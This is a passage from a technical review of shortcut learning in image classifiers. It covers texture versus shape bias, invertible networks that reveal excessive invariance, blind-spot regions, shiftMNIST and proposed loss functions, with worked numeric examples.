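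*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) suggests that a real ResNet-50 is somewhere between the two. On the cue-conflict images, it chose the texture's category 48.4% of the time, the shape's category 11.7% and some other category about 40%. If shape had no influence, the answers that did not match the texture would be spread evenly over the other 15 categories, so about 3.4% of all answers would match the shape by chance. The actual rate is more than three times as high, so the network does not ignore shape completely.

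### Training data and cropping

Hermann and colleagues also tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting shape and texture, using one or the other as the correct label. One set consisted of Navon figures, in which a large letter (the shape) is made of copies of a small letter (the texture). The two letters differ only in scale, which makes the comparison fairer than with natural textures. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it faster and from fewer examples.

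Geirhos and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by changing the training data. They gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape 81% of the time. Its first choice was correct for 60.18% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.13% for the normal network. When they trained the network on both kinds of image and then further on ordinary photographs alone, accuracy rose to 76.72%.

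Hermann and colleagues traced part of the preference for texture to the usual training on random crops, which can be as small as 8% of the picture. A small crop of a dog contains plenty of fur but seldom the dog's whole outline, so texture becomes the more reliable clue. When trained on fixed central crops instead, all four networks they tested chose by shape more often. For ResNet-50, the share of choices based on shape rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

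They then returned to random crops and added distortions that change how a surface looks. Each row of the table includes all the changes above it:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape choices | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| More frequent distortions | 55.2% | 72.0% |
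| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The first three changes barely reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs. The later ones gradually lowered it, but accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the same categories rose from 22.4% to 30.5% over the whole series. Even the last network was far from the human result, with 38.3% of all its answers matching the shape and 23.3% matching the texture.

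Changing the architecture had less effect. A network that replaced convolution with attention (weighting other parts of the image by their content) chose by shape 20.2% of the time, compared with 23.2% for a matching ResNet-50. CORnet-S, designed to resemble the visual system of primates, did so 20.3% of the time.

The loss of ImageNet accuracy suggests that texture is partly a legitimate feature for classifying those images. Hermann and colleagues point out that ImageNet includes many dog breeds of similar shape, which a model may have to tell apart by their coats. A network that did so would be following the labels that people assigned.

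### Shape inside the network

A network may also detect an object's shape and then make little use of it. Hermann and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier on their inner activations to name either the shape or the texture of a cue-conflict image. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. The classifier identified shape 77.9% of the time and texture 65.6% of the time from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The figures for a late layer of ResNet-50 were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape accuracy fell in later layers, and Hermann and colleagues suggest that the networks' classification layers remove shape information.

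Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, tested whether a frozen network also encodes where an object's outline is. They added three convolutional layers to ResNet-50 and trained only those layers to mark which pixels belonged to an object. The score below is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes.

| ResNet-50 underneath the add-on | Object or background | Category of each pixel |
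|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 58.0% | 6.0% |
| Trained on ImageNet, then frozen | 79.8% | 61.6% |
| Trained for this task together with the add-on | 82.2% | 68.1% |

The frozen network, which had never been trained to find outlines, came within 2.4 points of one that had. But in ordinary photographs, the add-on can also find an object by its texture. When Islam and colleagues tested on pictures with replaced textures, the scores fell to 45.7% for outlines and 8.5% for categories. The add-on had never seen such pictures, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the drop. Hermann and colleagues' classifiers are better evidence that shape information is present, because they learned from images in which shape and texture indicated different categories.

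Islam and colleagues also estimated how many of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last stage encode each feature. They repainted one photograph in two textures and measured how closely each unit's responses to the two versions agreed. If ρ is the correlation between the responses over many such pairs, the information they share is at least

−½ log(1 − ρ²),

provided that the responses follow a bell curve. Pairs of different objects with the same texture gave the matching measure for texture. Adding up the correlations over all units led to estimates of 349 units for shape and 692 for texture. Training on images with painted textures changed the estimates to 536 and 477.

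The difference between the two networks is more informative than the absolute numbers. By the same method, the network limited to 9-by-9-pixel patches has 276 shape units, even though it can't take in a whole outline. Much of what the method counts as shape must therefore be local.

### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding. They object that the texture in cue-conflict images includes colours and pieces of shape, such as parts of chairs, and that it fills the background as well as the object. They add that the icons people clicked were silhouettes, which might have made unsure participants more likely to choose by shape.

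Their alternative is to weaken one feature and measure how much accuracy remains. They cut photographs into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, or used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people took part, choosing from written category names instead of icons, and the networks classified the same photographs. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals:

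| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
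| DeiT (vision transformer) | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| Swin (vision transformer) | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP (vision transformer trained with captions) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

A network that relied on texture alone should cope well with shuffling, since each piece keeps its texture. The ResNet-50 with basic training kept only 27.6% of its accuracy with the finer grid, so it must have used something larger than texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Baker and colleagues inferred something similar from silhouettes. The conclusion also fits the cue-conflict results if the networks were partly responding to pieces of shape inside the textures.

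The comparison between texture and shape is less secure because the alterations were not equally strong. In the researchers' checks, which used almost the same filter settings, the filter left about 52% of an image's texture by their measure, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of its shape. A stronger filter might reveal more dependence on texture than the table shows. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which can confuse a network quite apart from the missing shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

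The features that models relied on also varied with the kind of image. When ResNet-50 was trained separately on different collections, removing colour substantially hurt performance on most of the medical datasets, and reducing texture did the most damage on aerial and satellite images. Colour can be a valid diagnostic sign in a skin or tissue image, and fields in aerial images may differ mainly in texture, so a preference for shape would not help everywhere.

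The shape percentages from 2018 and 2019 describe older networks and training methods, and the 2025 results show how much both matter. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy that the same ResNet-50 kept under the finer shuffle. But some modern training methods blank out parts of images, which Burgert and colleagues note resembles shuffling and may have prepared networks for the test. A newer design was not enough by itself, since EfficientNet kept even less accuracy than the basic ResNet-50.

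The three vision transformers trained without captions kept between 63.6% and 73.0% under the finer shuffle. The lowest, ViT, did about as well as the ResNet-50 with modern training, so the result doesn't support a general advantage for transformers. The three transformers also have more than three times as many weights as that ResNet-50. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, came closest to people on almost every measure and was within a point of them on the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues suggest that captions direct training towards the meaning of a picture and away from surface detail. They did not train the same network on the same pictures with and without captions, so CLIP's much larger and more varied training data could be responsible.

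## Changing an image while the network's output stays fixed

In the experiments described so far, researchers changed a chosen feature, such as a pixel, a digit or a texture, and measured how a network responded. Jacobsen and colleagues instead held every logit fixed and examined how much of the image could still change. They could replace the digit in an MNIST image or the object in an ImageNet photograph without changing the network's output.

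Finding such images usually takes a search, which can fail even when the images exist. The researchers avoided this problem by using a network that can also run backwards, from its output to the image.

### Networks that can run backwards

Most networks discard part of their input along the way, so nobody can calculate the exact image from the final activations. An invertible network keeps everything. Different images always lead to different final activations, and each image can be recovered from its own. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built such a network for ImageNet. Each block splits its activations into two halves, u and v, and computes

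new u = v, and new v = u + f(v),

leaving aside a step that only rearranges the numbers. Here f is a small convolutional network. It discards information, but this does no harm because v is also passed on unchanged. To undo the block, we read off v, calculate f(v) again and subtract it. For example, if u = 3, v = 2 and f squares its input, the new halves are 2 and 3 + 2² = 7. Going backwards, v is 2, and u is 7 − 2² = 3.

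No layer of such a network can hold fewer numbers than the input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and so does every layer of the version with an exact inverse for any set of activations. That version's top-1 error, the share of test photographs for which the highest-scoring class is wrong, was 26.7%, compared with 24.7% for ResNet-50. A version with wider layers and about six times as many weights matched ResNet-50. *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) made a different design invertible by limiting how much each layer can stretch distances. On MNIST, the version with the strictest limit had an error of 0.86%, and the other four had errors of 0.40% to 0.42%, compared with 0.38% without the limit. So a network can classify well without discarding information in its inner layers.

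The i-RevNet still discards information at the very end, when it averages its activations over the picture and computes 1,000 logits from the averages. Jacobsen and colleagues made this last step invertible too, so that the logits are simply some of the final activations. The final activations then have two parts:

- **z_s** contains the logits, 10 for MNIST or 1,000 for ImageNet, and alone determines the decision.
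- **z_n** contains all the other activations, which the decision ignores.

The letters stand for "semantic" and "nuisance", the information the two parts ought to contain. For a photograph of 150,528 numbers, z_n has 149,528. The ImageNet network's top-1 error was 29.5%, about five percentage points worse than ResNet-50's but still ordinary, so a failure to learn the task doesn't explain the findings.

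### Combining the output of one image with the rest of another

The method, called metameric sampling, takes two images, A and B. The researchers run both through the network, keep z_s from A and z_n from B, and run the network backwards on the combination:

new image = inverse(z_s of A, z_n of B).

The new image is constructed to have the same logits as A, so the classifier gives it the same label with the same confidence and ranks the other classes in the same order. The experiment is needed only to show what the image looks like.

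A very small invertible network shows how this works. Its inputs are the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from the earlier example, and people again go by the sign of the second number. The network computes

z_s = 2 × first number + second number, and z_n = second number,

and answers "plus" if z_s is positive. To invert it, we read off the second number from z_n, subtract it from z_s and divide the result by 2.

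| Input | z_s | z_n | Classifier's answer | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | plus | plus |
| B = (−1, −1) | −3 | −1 | minus | minus |
| Combination = (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | plus | minus |

The combination has the same score as A, but its second number comes from B, so its correct label is minus. A network that used only the second number would pass this test. Its z_s would be the second number and its z_n the first, so the combination would be (−1, 1), which both people and the network would label plus.

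Ideally, z_s would hold everything that identifies the object, and z_n would hold things like its position and the background. Combining a cat's z_s with a dog's z_n would then produce a cat, perhaps in the dog's surroundings. In the experiments, however, the new images looked like the source of z_n, the part of the activations that the decision ignores. Jacobsen and colleagues report the same result for almost any image in both MNIST and ImageNet.

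Two images with equal logits show that the network is invariant to the whole change from one to the other, but it may still respond to each part of that change. In the small example, changing only the second number, from (1, 1) to (1, −1), lowers the score from 3 to 1. The combined change keeps the score at 3 because the first number also rises from 1 to 2, which makes up the difference. Shuffling the photographs in Shah and colleagues' joined pictures was a more direct test in this respect, because it changed one known feature and left the digits alone.

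### Moving between the two spheres

In the task with two spheres, a point's distance from the centre determines its label, so the label doesn't depend on human judgment. Besides the classifier with the built-in flaw, Jacobsen and colleagues trained an invertible network on this task, and it reached 100% accuracy. They could still move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's output, by changing only z_n.

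Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had devised the task, with spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. One of their networks was simple enough to show exactly how such a fault can hide. After rotating the input to suitable axes, it computes

score = α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²,

and answers "inner" if the score is below 1. (The z's here are just the rotated coordinates.) It classifies every possible point correctly only if each α is between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1.

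After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones, although 325 of its 500 α's were outside this range. A random point's squared length is spread over all 500 directions, so its score is close to the average α times the squared radius. If the average is 0.8, inner points score about 0.8 and outer points about 0.8 × 1.69 = 1.35, and the network classifies both correctly. But if one of the α's is 0.5, a point that lies entirely along that axis scores 0.5 on the inner sphere and about 0.85 on the outer one, so the network classifies it as "inner" in both cases.

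Random sampling could produce such points, but it almost never would. Gilmer and colleagues estimate this network's error rate at about 1 in 10²⁰. The fault can be avoided. When they trained the same network on a continuous supply of new points, 50 million in all, every α ended up in the correct range. In another run, they started from a perfect solution, and further training lowered the average loss but made errors possible within 1,000 steps.

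### Ordinary networks and matched activations

Invertibility makes the images easy to calculate, but the problem also occurs in networks without it. Jacobsen and colleagues also used ResNet-152, an ordinary network with no inverse. They adjusted the pixels of one image by gradient descent until its logits approximately matched those of another image. The class the network assigned to the result again differed from the class people saw.

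A network is a continuous function, and no continuous function can map 150,528 numbers to 1,000 and still give every image its own set of logits. Near almost any image, there are at least 149,528 independent directions in which a very small step leaves the logits practically unchanged. Even a perfect classifier would therefore have a large logit pre-image. But the difference in dimension doesn't determine which images the pre-image contains. The experiments found recognisable images of other classes in it, although it could have contained only the same object in other poses and noise that nobody could label.

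Sabour and colleagues had already matched activations inside ordinary networks, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. Their attack starts with an image x and looks for a small change δ that brings the activations h at a chosen layer close to those of a target image t:

minimise the distance between h(x + δ) and h(t), with no entry of δ larger than ε.

The limit ε keeps the altered image looking like x. The attack succeeded on four convolutional networks, including AlexNet and GoogLeNet. Pictures reconstructed from the matched activations with a separate method resembled the target.

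Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, ran a similar experiment on CLIP and ImageBind, two models that turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs can use for many tasks. They altered photographs so that each had nearly the same embedding as a completely different photograph. The changes were so slight that they had to multiply the pixel differences by 50 to display them. ImageBind then assigned both photographs to the same class. The researchers report the same result for every image they tried. Since many applications may rely on one embedding model, its errors would affect all of them.

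Each of these altered images, like the 3 that a model classifies as an 8, shows excessive invariance when compared with the target and excessive sensitivity when compared with the original. We need to look at the images in between to show that a network is insensitive over a wide area and not only at one odd point next to a normal photograph.

### Connected regions of equal confidence

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, changed one photograph step by step towards another while keeping the network's confidence in the starting class high. In their main example, a photograph of a goose gradually becomes one of a Scottish terrier, and an ordinary ResNet-50 keeps classifying it as a goose with almost full confidence.

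At each step, their algorithm computes the gradient g, the direction in pixel space in which the loss for "goose" rises fastest. It then takes the difference d between the terrier and the current image and removes the part that lies along g:

step = η × (d − g(g·d)/‖g‖²),

where η sets the step size. If the image had only two pixels, with g = (1, 0) and d = (3, 4), the algorithm would drop the 3 and move a fraction of (0, 4). To a first approximation, such a step leaves the confidence unchanged. Since the approximation isn't exact, the algorithm also adds a small nudge against the gradient, which restores lost confidence, and it stops if the confidence still falls too far.

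The researchers started with about 1,000 ImageNet photographs and gradually changed each one towards each of five photographs of other classes. They tested ordinarily trained and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer. The table shows how far the final images were from their targets (the root-mean-square difference in pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1) and the average confidence in the starting class.

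| Network | Distance from target | Confidence at start | Confidence along straight lines | Confidence inside triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.011 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.046 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

A distance of 0.008 is about two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so the final images for the ordinary ResNet-50 are almost indistinguishable from the target photographs. The "straight lines" are direct blends of the starting photograph and a final image. Confidence stayed high along these lines too, which was not guaranteed because the algorithm can take a curved path. The same region extended towards all the targets, and Balasubramanian and colleagues describe it as star-like, with the starting photograph at the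 centre and an arm towards each target. They suggest that there may be as many arms as there are images of other classes, but this extrapolates far beyond the five targets tested per photograph.

The researchers also used the usual method of matching activations to alter one photograph until ResNet-50 assigned it to the class of another. In this case, when they blended the altered photograph with the other, the network's confidence was high at both ends but dropped almost to zero in between. Two images that a network treats alike may therefore lie in separate regions, even when a feature-matching attack succeeds.

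The large number of dimensions helps explain why the arms exist. A ReLU network is made up of linear pieces, and within each piece a single output is constant along all directions but one. Each piece that a straight line crosses typically rules out one more direction. If an image has d pixel values, a line that crosses n pieces therefore typically leaves d − n directions in which the output stays constant throughout. With 150,528 pixel values, a line could cross thousands of pieces and leave most directions available.

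The far ends of the arms matter most for the argument about excessive invariance. Halfway along an arm, the image blends a goose and a terrier, so "goose" may be as good an answer as any. The same applies to the triangles, which contain blends of the starting photograph and two of the final images. The image at the far end of an arm is so close to an ordinary image of a terrier that it's also a conventional adversarial example. The arm ends there because confidence in "goose" drops sharply if the line continues even slightly further.

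The algorithm also holds only the probability of the starting class fixed. If that probability is 0.99, the probabilities of the other 999 classes can't change much in absolute terms, but their logits can still shift considerably. Jacobsen and colleagues met a stricter condition by keeping all 1,000 logits the same, but they did not examine whether a connected path led from one image to the other in an ordinary photograph classifier.

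### Whether mixed images are a fair test

One objection is that no camera would ever produce these images. An invertible network's combinations and the final images of a walk contain exactly the adjustments needed to keep the output fixed, which real photographs would contain only by an extreme coincidence. An ordinary test set is better for estimating how often a classifier will be wrong in normal use.

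*Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence on what natural images with given logits look like. The researchers trained a generator, a network that produces pictures, to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from their logits alone. A second network judged whether each picture looked real and fitted the logits, so the generator learned to produce natural-looking images. The reconstructions, at 64 by 64 pixels, preserved colours, textures and backgrounds surprisingly well, and people could usually recognise the object. They lost details such as exact positions and whether the picture was mirrored.

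The generator also received random numbers, which let it produce several pictures for the same logits. These pictures differed mainly in pose, size, position and small details of shape, which are mostly nuisance changes. The generator could not have produced these pictures if the logits contained no information about the object's appearance.

The small invertible network shows how both findings can be true. Among the training inputs, only (1, 1) has a score of 3. A generator trained on those inputs would learn to reconstruct (1, 1) from that score and never produce (2, −1), although the network gives both the same score. The logits can identify a natural image because the generator has learned which features usually occur together. Metameric sampling breaks up those combinations.

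The reconstructions also match the network's original output less closely than their appearance suggests. When Teterwak and colleagues fed them back into the standard ResNet-152, only 49.3% of the reconstructions of correctly classified photographs received the original label. The rest were outside even the decision pre-image of the photograph they were supposed to match. The reconstructions are a reasonable guide to how typical photographs with similar logits look, but they don't rule out very different images with identical logits.

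How much the objection matters depends on the claim. Mixed images are a poor measure of everyday accuracy, but they are a fair test of whether a network's output guarantees anything about what the image shows. People can easily label these images, so they count as examples of excessive invariance under the definition. They would also matter in practice if someone made one on purpose. Jacobsen and colleagues consider such examples useful for revealing errors that appear once inputs no longer resemble the training data, and they attribute these errors partly to the cross-entropy loss.

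Adversarially trained networks seem to do better on some of these tests. In Teterwak and colleagues' study, four people compared image reconstructions from a standard ResNet-152 and an adversarially trained one, and judged those from the adversarially trained network closer to the original 76.5% of the time. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that images with similar inner activations in such networks also have similar content, unlike in standard networks. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), which searched for matched images without using gradients, found that people recognised those from an adversarially trained network significantly more often.

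The walks from one photograph to another complicate this. Adversarial training made it harder to get close to the target, and the final images for DeiT-S contained visible traces of the starting photograph. But with ResNet-50, the final images still looked very much like their targets, and average confidence inside the triangles rose from 0.56 to 0.83. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks more invariant over large regions. Their figures support this for ResNet-50, but for DeiT-S that average fell from 0.68 to 0.59, partly because the adversarially trained version was less confident to begin with.

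## A pixel that encodes the digit, and the role of the training loss

Jacobsen and colleagues traced much of the invariance they had found to the cross-entropy loss, which does not require a network to use everything that predicts the label. To test this, they built a dataset called shiftMNIST, in which every training image contains two clues to its digit. They then trained the same network with a different loss to see whether it would use both.

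### The shiftMNIST test

The dataset has two versions. In the first, each training image has one added pixel whose position depends on the digit, so every 3 has it in the same place. The test images don't have this pixel. In the second version, each digit in the training set has its own kind of background texture, and the test images pair digits with textures at random.

The researchers trained an ordinary ResNet and the fully invertible network, whose activations split into the logits z_s and the remainder z_n. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers, which would be 90% for random guessing.

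| Network and loss | Training images | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | about 0% | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | about 0% | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, new loss | about 0% | 34.73% | 59.99% |

A ResNet-20 that Wolff and Wolff trained on unmodified MNIST classified 99.55% of the digits correctly, so the errors come from the features the networks learned to use rather than from digits that are hard to read. Without the pixel, the ResNet trained on images containing it still classified about 26% of images correctly, so it made some use of the digit itself. This is somewhat better than the near-chance results in the CIFAR-10 pixel experiments.

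Without the pixel, only the digit indicates the label, so a high error means that the network can hardly use the digit. Shuffled textures, like cue-conflict images, show only which clue the network relies on more.

In Wolff and Wolff's version of the pixel experiment, networks trained on moderately uniform digits did well when given both the pixel and the digit, but poorly when given only one of them. A network can evidently learn to depend on both, so its failure without the pixel does not prove that it ignored the digit in training.

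### Label information in bits

Jacobsen and colleagues explain the errors with mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For a label y and some feature z, it is

I(y; z) = sum over all pairs of p(y, z) × log₂ [p(y, z) / (p(y) × p(z))],

where p(y, z) is how often the pair occurs. The result is in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

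In the earlier example, the training inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the label is the sign of the second number. The first number is 1 in half of cases, always with the label plus, and −1 in the other half, always with minus. Each of these two combinations of first number and label contributes ½ × log₂ [½ / (½ × ½)] = ½, so the first number carries one bit of information about the label. If we shuffle the first number, each of the four possible combinations occurs a quarter of the time and contributes ¼ × log₂ 1 = 0, so the first number carries no information about the label.

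An invertible network keeps all the information in its input, so z_s and z_n together reveal as much about the label as the image does. This total can be divided into two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

The first part is what the logits reveal. The second is what z_n adds for someone who already knows the logits. In the example, let z_s be the first number and z_n the second:

| | Total | In z_s | Added by z_n | In z_n on its own |
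|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| First number shuffled | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

During training, z_s and z_n each contain enough information to determine the label, so z_n adds nothing once z_s is known. After the shuffle, only z_n still determines the label.

### What cross-entropy leaves out

Cross-entropy depends on the logits alone. If we measure it in bits, it sets a minimum for the label information in them:

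I(y; z_s) ≥ uncertainty about the label − average cross-entropy.

For ten equally common digits, the label's uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. A network with an average loss of 0.02 bits therefore has at least 3.30 bits of label information in its logits. It can reach this loss by using the pixel, the digit or both. Cross-entropy has no term that decreases when label information moves from z_n into the logits, no matter how much remains unused in z_n.

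This explains why a network can ignore the digit, but not why it tends to rely on the pixel. Both clues carry the same 3.32 bits in training, so a network that used only the digit could achieve an equally low loss. Wolff and Wolff make this criticism. Their own account, based on signal and noise, addresses why networks tend to use the pixel, as do the explanations based on gradients.

### Independence cross-entropy

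The remedy that Jacobsen and colleagues propose, independence cross-entropy, adds a second classifier that tries to read the label from z_n. If p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label from z_s, and q is the probability that the second classifier assigns to it from z_n, the loss for one image is

−log p + log q.

Training adjusts the network to lower this sum and the second classifier to raise it. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is highest when z_n reveals the label. With ten digits and base-2 logarithms, log q is 0 if the second classifier gives the correct digit a probability of 1, and about −3.32 if it gives all ten digits equal probability. The network can therefore lower its loss by removing information about the label from z_n.

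The network must be invertible, because an ordinary one could satisfy the second term by discarding the digit's shape. An invertible network keeps all the information in its input, so whatever it removes from z_n has to go into z_s.

On the training data, cross-entropy already makes the label information that z_n adds to z_s close to zero. The new term reduces the label information that z_n carries on its own, which is the last column of the table above. That column shows the unused second clue before any shift occurs.

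### What the theorem guarantees

Jacobsen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, z_s contains all the available label information even after the data change. The theorem starts from a network whose z_n contains no label information in training, and it makes two assumptions about the change:

- The change does not make z_n more informative about the label than it was in training.
- The change does not create synergy, meaning that z_n reveals no more about the label in combination with z_s than it does alone.

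Two coin flips illustrate synergy. If the label is "plus" when the coins match and "minus" when they differ, either coin alone reveals nothing, but the two together reveal the label. The proof is short. After the change,

I(y; z_n | z_s) ≤ I(y; z_n) ≤ I(y; z_n) in training = 0.

The first step uses the assumption about synergy, and the second uses the other assumption. Since z_n adds nothing to z_s, all the label information must be in z_s.

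The guarantee covers the information in the logits, not the decision made from them. Suppose the inputs have a third number that is unrelated to the label, and a network puts this number in z_n. Its logit for plus is 2 × the first number + the second number, and its logit for minus is the second number.

| First two numbers | Logit for plus | Logit for minus | Answer | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
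| (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | plus | plus |
| (−1, −1) | −3 | −1 | minus | minus |
| (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | plus | minus |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | minus | plus |

Both assumptions hold, because the logits contain the whole second number and z_n contains no information about the label before or after the shuffle. But the network's answer depends only on the first number, because the second cancels out when we compare the logits. The network is therefore wrong on half of the shuffled inputs, even though every correct label could be worked out from the logits. To get the right answers, we would have to train a new decision rule on shifted data, much like retraining the last layer.

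The first assumption can also fail in an ordinary shuffle. Suppose a network with only the original two inputs uses their sum as z_s and their difference as z_n. In training the two numbers always match, so their difference is always 0 and the second classifier learns nothing from it. After the shuffle, the difference is 2 for (1, −1) and −2 for (−1, 1), so z_n reveals the correct label. The sum is 0 for both inputs and can't distinguish them. More generally, a z_n that records whether two clues agree looks harmless in training but becomes informative when the clues disagree.

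In practice, the second classifier also has to be good enough to find the label information in z_n. If it finds none, there may be none left, or the information may be in a form that this classifier can't detect.

### How much the new loss helped

The new loss reduced errors substantially in both tests, but by less than the reported gains of about 38 and 28 percentage points. Jacobsen and colleagues compare the invertible network trained with the new loss to the ResNet trained with cross-entropy, so the gains also reflect the change in architecture.

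| | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| From ResNet to invertible network, both with cross-entropy | 16.7 points | 14.1 points |
| From cross-entropy to the new loss, both with the invertible network | 22.4 points | 13.7 points |
| Both changes together | 39.1 points | 27.8 points |

For textures, changing the network helped slightly more than changing the loss. The paper reports a combined gain of 38.33 points on the pixel test, but the error rates in the same table differ by 39.07. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

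The result supports part of the diagnosis, since changing only the loss made the same network use the digit more. But its error rate with the pixel removed was still 34.73%, whereas a network that had learned to recognize digits properly would make very few errors. The error rates alone don't show whether the remaining errors come from an imperfect second classifier, a shift that breaks the theorem's assumptions, or a decision rule that uses the logits incorrectly.

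### Keeping more information in an ordinary network

*Learning to Find Correlated Features by Maximizing Information Flow* (Shen, Li and Liu, 2019) tests another remedy on textured shiftMNIST, which is to train an ordinary convolutional network to lose less information from one layer to the next. During training, a small helper network receives pairs of activations from neighbouring layers and learns to detect whether both came from the same place in the same image. The better it can do this, the more information the layers share, so the training loss falls when the main network makes the pairs easier to recognise. The helper is removed after training, so it adds no computation when the network is in use.

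They measured how often the network's answer matched the digit and how often it matched the texture. They chose the training checkpoint in two ways, by the best digit accuracy or the best texture accuracy on validation images with random textures.

| Training and choice of network | Matches digit | Matches texture |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, best on digits | 12.44% | 95.07% |
| Ordinary, best on textures | 12.05% | 96.44% |
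| With helper, best on digits | 54.54% | 40.41% |
| With helper, best on textures | 31.78% | 69.00% |

The first two rows show that ordinary networks follow the texture. The helper made a large difference, and 54.54% is higher than the 40.01% achieved with Jacobsen and colleagues' loss. But the researchers chose the network using validation images in which the textures had already been shuffled. When they chose by texture accuracy instead, digit accuracy was below 40.01%. The two studies also used very different networks, so the comparison does not show which method is better.

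Shen and colleagues argue that no method should be expected to score much above 50% here, because the training images do not show whether the task is to name digits or textures, and preferring the digit is a human prior. Random pairing makes the two clues agree on 10% of images, so a network that followed each clue on half of the remaining images would match the digit on about 55% of all images. By this standard, the network with the helper treated the two clues almost equally, and even the 59.99% error with independence cross-entropy is not far from an even split. The argument does not apply to the version with the missing pixel, where nothing conflicts with the digit.

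Neither method seems to have a published test on ordinary photographs in this form. Shen and colleagues left natural images to future work. *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck* (2023) adapts independence cross-entropy and similarly uses adversarial training to remove label information from the nuisance part. It replaces the invertible network with an autoencoder, which compresses an input and learns to reconstruct it. The autoencoder only has to reconstruct inputs like those in the training data, so its design is more flexible and the method is easier to scale. However, the method no longer guarantees that all information is preserved for arbitrary inputs. This could matter because Jacobsen and colleagues found the problem in images from outside the training data.

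### Large margins as a cause

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, also blame cross-entropy, but for a different reason. They study tasks where the intended feature fully determines the label and the shortcut is only partly reliable. Networks could bring the loss to zero using the intended feature alone, so it seems puzzling that they depend on the shortcut.

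Their explanation uses the margin, which is the label (+1 or −1) times the network's score. When the answer is correct, the margin is positive and grows with the network's confidence. For a linear model whose classes can be separated perfectly, gradient descent on cross-entropy eventually favours the rule with the smallest weights (measured by the square root of the sum of their squares) that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. This rule need not rely on the most accurate feature.

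To show this, Puli and colleagues generated inputs of 300 numbers. One, the intended feature, equalled the label. Another was a shortcut with the value 10 or −10, whose sign matched the label 90% of the time. The other 298 were random noise. Because the shortcut is ten times as large as the intended feature, a weight of 0.1 on it contributes as much as a weight of 1 on the intended feature. The shortcut is wrong on a tenth of the training examples, but the model can fit those by spreading small weights over the many noise numbers.

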